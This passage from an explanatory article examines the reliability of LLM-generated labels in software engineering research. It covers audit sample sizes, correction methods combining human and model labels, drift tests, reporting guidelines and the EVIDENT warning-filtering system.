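Part of the risk comes from the significance threshold. If human labels give p = 0.04, changing a few labels can push the result above 0.05 without changing the estimate much. Errors were most common near the threshold, where the rate of false differences approached 70%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was wrong by 40% on average.

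The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, so the results don't give an error rate for current software engineering studies. But wrong labels create false differences in the same way in any field.

### How many labels to audit

Filtering labels by confidence, adding more model votes or checking an analyser's notes in a separate call may reduce errors, but none of these methods measures how many errors remain. Measuring that requires an audit in which people label a random sample without seeing the model's answers.

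The size of the audit depends on the precision the researcher needs. To estimate a rate r to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the number of items is about

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / m²

To measure a specificity of 0.90 to within 5 percentage points, a researcher needs 139 commits that are not bug fixes, and to measure a sensitivity of 0.80 with the same precision, 246 that are. Only one commit in ten is a bug fix, so a random sample would need about 2,460 commits to include 246 bug fixes.

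*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* notes that related fields commonly use 100 comparisons without further justification. In the example, 100 random commits would include about ten bug fixes. If the model found eight of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

Drawing separate samples from each of the model's labels is often more efficient. Suppose people check 100 commits that the model labelled "bug fix" and 100 that it labelled "other". They would find that about 47% of the first group and 2.4% of the second are bug fixes. Weighting these rates by the size of each group gives the true share:

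0.17 × 0.47 + 0.83 × 0.024 = 0.10

The weights are essential. Without them, the 200 checked commits would suggest that about 25% are bug fixes.

### Combining human and model labels

After an audit, a researcher could ignore the model and use only the human labels, or combine the two. The simplest combination starts with the model's total and adds the average correction from the audit. In a random audit of 200 commits with the error rates above, people would typically find 18 false positives and 4 missed bug fixes:

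0.17 + (4 − 18) / 200 = 0.10

Whether this beats using the human labels alone depends on the model. The table shows the 95% margin of error for a true share of 10% when people label 200 commits from a much larger collection.

| Method | Model with Se 0.80, Sp 0.90 | Model with Se 0.95, Sp 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Model total plus average correction | ±4.5 points | ±1.6 points |
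| The same, with the best weight for the model | ±3.4 points | ±1.6 points |
| 100 human labels from each model label | ±3.0 points | ±1.4 points |

The simple correction is slightly worse than ignoring the model when the weaker model is used, but it cuts the margin by more than half with the better one.

Baumann and colleagues tested two methods that apply this idea to regressions. Design-based Supervised Learning (DSL) uses the audited items to correct for the model's errors and requires every item to have a known chance of selection. Confidence-Driven Inference (CDI) also sends more of the likely errors to people and adjusts how much weight it gives the model's labels.

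Replacing the model's labels with human ones on the audited items did not work, because 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no real difference still appeared to show one. With 100 human labels, CDI cut this rate to the intended 5%, and using the human labels alone cut it to about 10%. However, the corrected methods missed many more real differences, raising the miss rate by up to 60 percentage points.

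With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. But the comparison favours human labels. The datasets had at most about 10,000 items, so the 1,000 labels covered between about 10% and 70% of each one. The researchers also judged each method by whether it reached the same conclusion as the full set of human labels for that dataset. In a study of a million commits, 1,000 human labels would cover only 0.1%, so adding labels from an accurate model would help more.

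In economics, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) likewise argue in *Large Language Models* that researchers have to combine LLM outputs with other data to get valid estimates.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to label why 86,726 LLM-written programs had failed to compile or crashed. To audit these labels, it compared them with two experts' labels for 300 compilation errors and 300 runtime errors, 75 of each kind from each of four programming languages. The model's labels matched the experts' exactly in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the kind of error.

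They then corrected the total for each cause:

corrected count = reported count × precision / recall

The correction multiplies the count by precision and divides it by recall, which is also called sensitivity. In the commit example, precision is 80 / 170 = 0.47, so the corrected count is 170 × 0.47 / 0.80 = 100. Nogueira and colleagues report that the correction changed none of the overall trends.

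The correction is much less reliable for rare causes. The audit included only four Rust compilation errors in the category "other", and the model identified one of them. Its precision was 1 and its recall 0.25, so the formula would multiply the count of such errors under the standard prompt by four, from 334 to 1,336, based on four programs.

### Fixed versions and drift tests

An audit measures the error rates of one model with one prompt. If either changes partway through a study, the audit may no longer apply. Suppose a researcher uses a model to identify bug-fix commits in date order, and an update halfway through makes the model produce more false positives. The project will then seem to have had more bug fixes in its later years.

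Fixing the prompt and the model version prevents this but does not make the labels more accurate. Choosing both before seeing the results also stops a researcher from picking the combination that gives the preferred answer. Accidental errors still remain, at about 31% for GPT-4o in the tests by Baumann and colleagues.

A version name may not identify a model exactly because, as Imran and Zaman point out, a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its identifier. Open models avoid this problem because researchers can keep a copy of the exact files. In the prompt-quality study, ChatGPT moved from version 5.1 to 5.2 during the labelling, and the newer version scored 43 of the 265 prompts. The researchers compared both versions with the human scores and found no systematic difference.

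Imran and Zaman propose a routine test for such changes as part of OLAF, their framework for LLM labelling. Researchers keep a fixed set of 50 to 100 items labelled by at least two experts whose agreement reaches a kappa of 0.6 or more. Whenever the model, prompt or settings change, they have the model relabel the set and compare its agreement with the experts and its mix of labels with the earlier results.

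This would catch a large change but could easily miss a small one. Suppose 10 of 100 labels change from right to wrong after an update, and 5 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by five points, but the fall is not statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.30). In the commit example, a five-point fall in specificity would raise the reported share from 17% to 21.5%.

OLAF's six parts cover drift, agreement between individual labellers, consensus across a group, ways of combining several labels, calibration, and documentation. Researchers choose the parts that fit their task. Imran and Zaman warn that the framework may not suit questions without a stable answer.

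OLAF is a proposal that leaves testing to future work. To combine labels, it recommends a majority vote when models agree above a chosen threshold, and otherwise a statistical method that estimates each model's error pattern. Both can be unreliable when models share errors, and the statistical methods usually assume that labellers make errors independently.

### What the guidelines require

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, written by 22 contributors, covers labelling and other uses of LLMs. Its eight guidelines are to declare LLM use, report the model version and settings, describe the prompts and surrounding system, publish session records, choose suitable benchmarks and metrics, include an open model, validate outputs against human judgment, and discuss limitations.

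The guidelines distinguish what researchers "must" do from what they "should" do, and most of the "musts" concern disclosure. Researchers who replace human labellers must explain whether and how that is justified, but the guidelines only say they "should" check a sample against human experts. A study could therefore meet most or all of the requirements and still use inaccurate labels, although readers would have a better chance of noticing.

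The guidelines describe how to build a human reference for subjective judgments. Two or three experts label a first batch together and write down their decision rules. They then label further batches separately, and after each batch they discuss their differences and revise the rules. Once Krippendorff's alpha has stayed above 0.8 for two or three batches, one person may continue alone. In the prompt-quality study, agreement between the human scores before discussion was well below this standard, with kappas between −0.57 and 0.56 depending on the quality and the outcome.

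Some evidence suggests that better reporting is needed. The guidelines cite a review by Angermeir and colleagues of 85 papers about LLMs from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and supplied their materials. Only five of these had materials complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results.

The guidelines are based on expert discussion and published examples, as are many reporting guidelines in medicine. They are not based on a comparison of studies that do and don't follow them, so it is unclear whether they help. The thresholds, an alpha of 0.8 and OLAF's kappa of 0.6, are also conventions, and neither corresponds to a known limit on the error in a study's conclusions.

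### Letting an analyser decide

Some labels concern facts about a program that an analyser can establish. Li and colleagues use this in EVIDENT, the system behind the Android audio driver example. An LLM builds a small program around the suspect code, and the analyser Frama-C/Eva examines that program.

EVIDENT makes three checks for missing inputs or steps that could hide a bug:

- Numeric inputs must keep the full range that their type allows.
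- The analysis must reach the operation named in the warning.
- The program must not skip a step in the reported route to that operation while still reaching later ones.

If a check fails, the LLM gets the details and tries again. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if the program passes all three checks and the analyser rules out the error.

The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 Android kernel warnings, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. Depending on which of four models it used, EVIDENT removed 78 to 102 of the false alarms (48.8% to 63.8%) and none of the bugs. The table compares it with other methods, all using GPT-5.5. BugLens is an earlier LLM-based warning filter, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

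| Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Bugs wrongly removed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| EVIDENT, with inputs chosen by the model and no checks | 116 | 9 | 73.5% |
| EVIDENT, with the final decision made by the model | 98 | 4 | 67.0% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |

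EVIDENT has lower accuracy than BugLens and Codex because accuracy weights a retained false alarm and a missed bug equally. For security work, where a missed bug usually does more harm, EVIDENT's result is better.

The two altered versions of EVIDENT show that it is safer when the model neither chooses the input values nor makes the final decision. In one, the model chose the input values and often picked plausible ranges that excluded the values that caused the bug. In the other, the model saw the analyser's results but made the final decision itself, and it dismissed four bugs that the analyser had flagged, three of them because it misunderstood how C handles integers.

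EVIDENT costs about $0.50 per attempt with GPT-5.5, compared with just under one cent per warning for o4-mini in the Java study by Deshapriya and colleagues. Running each warning three times and using the majority result, as the experiment did, would raise EVIDENT's cost to about $1.50 per warning. Each warning takes about 10 minutes, mostly to run the analyser. Processing 80,000 warnings one after another would take more than 18 months, though they can be split across several computers.

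It also leaves many false alarms. With GPT-5.5, 58 remained. In 22, the analyser was not precise enough to rule out the error, and in 21, the small program used simplified functions that lacked an important restriction. Some cases had more than one cause.

EVIDENT missed none of 40 bugs, but its true miss rate could be as high as about 7% even if those bugs were a random sample. They were not, since 39 came from one detection tool and two groups of drivers. The three checks also cover only certain mistakes in building the program. The method needs a warning that traces a value through the code to a specific error, so it would not help with labeling a commit as a bug fix or a summary as concise.

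Researchers who count bugs also need to treat kept and dismissed warnings differently. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT kept 98 of the 200 warnings, but only 40 of those were bugs, so counting every kept warning as a bug would more than double the total. If people checked the 98 kept warnings and accepted the 102 dismissals, they would get the correct count in this dataset with about half the work.
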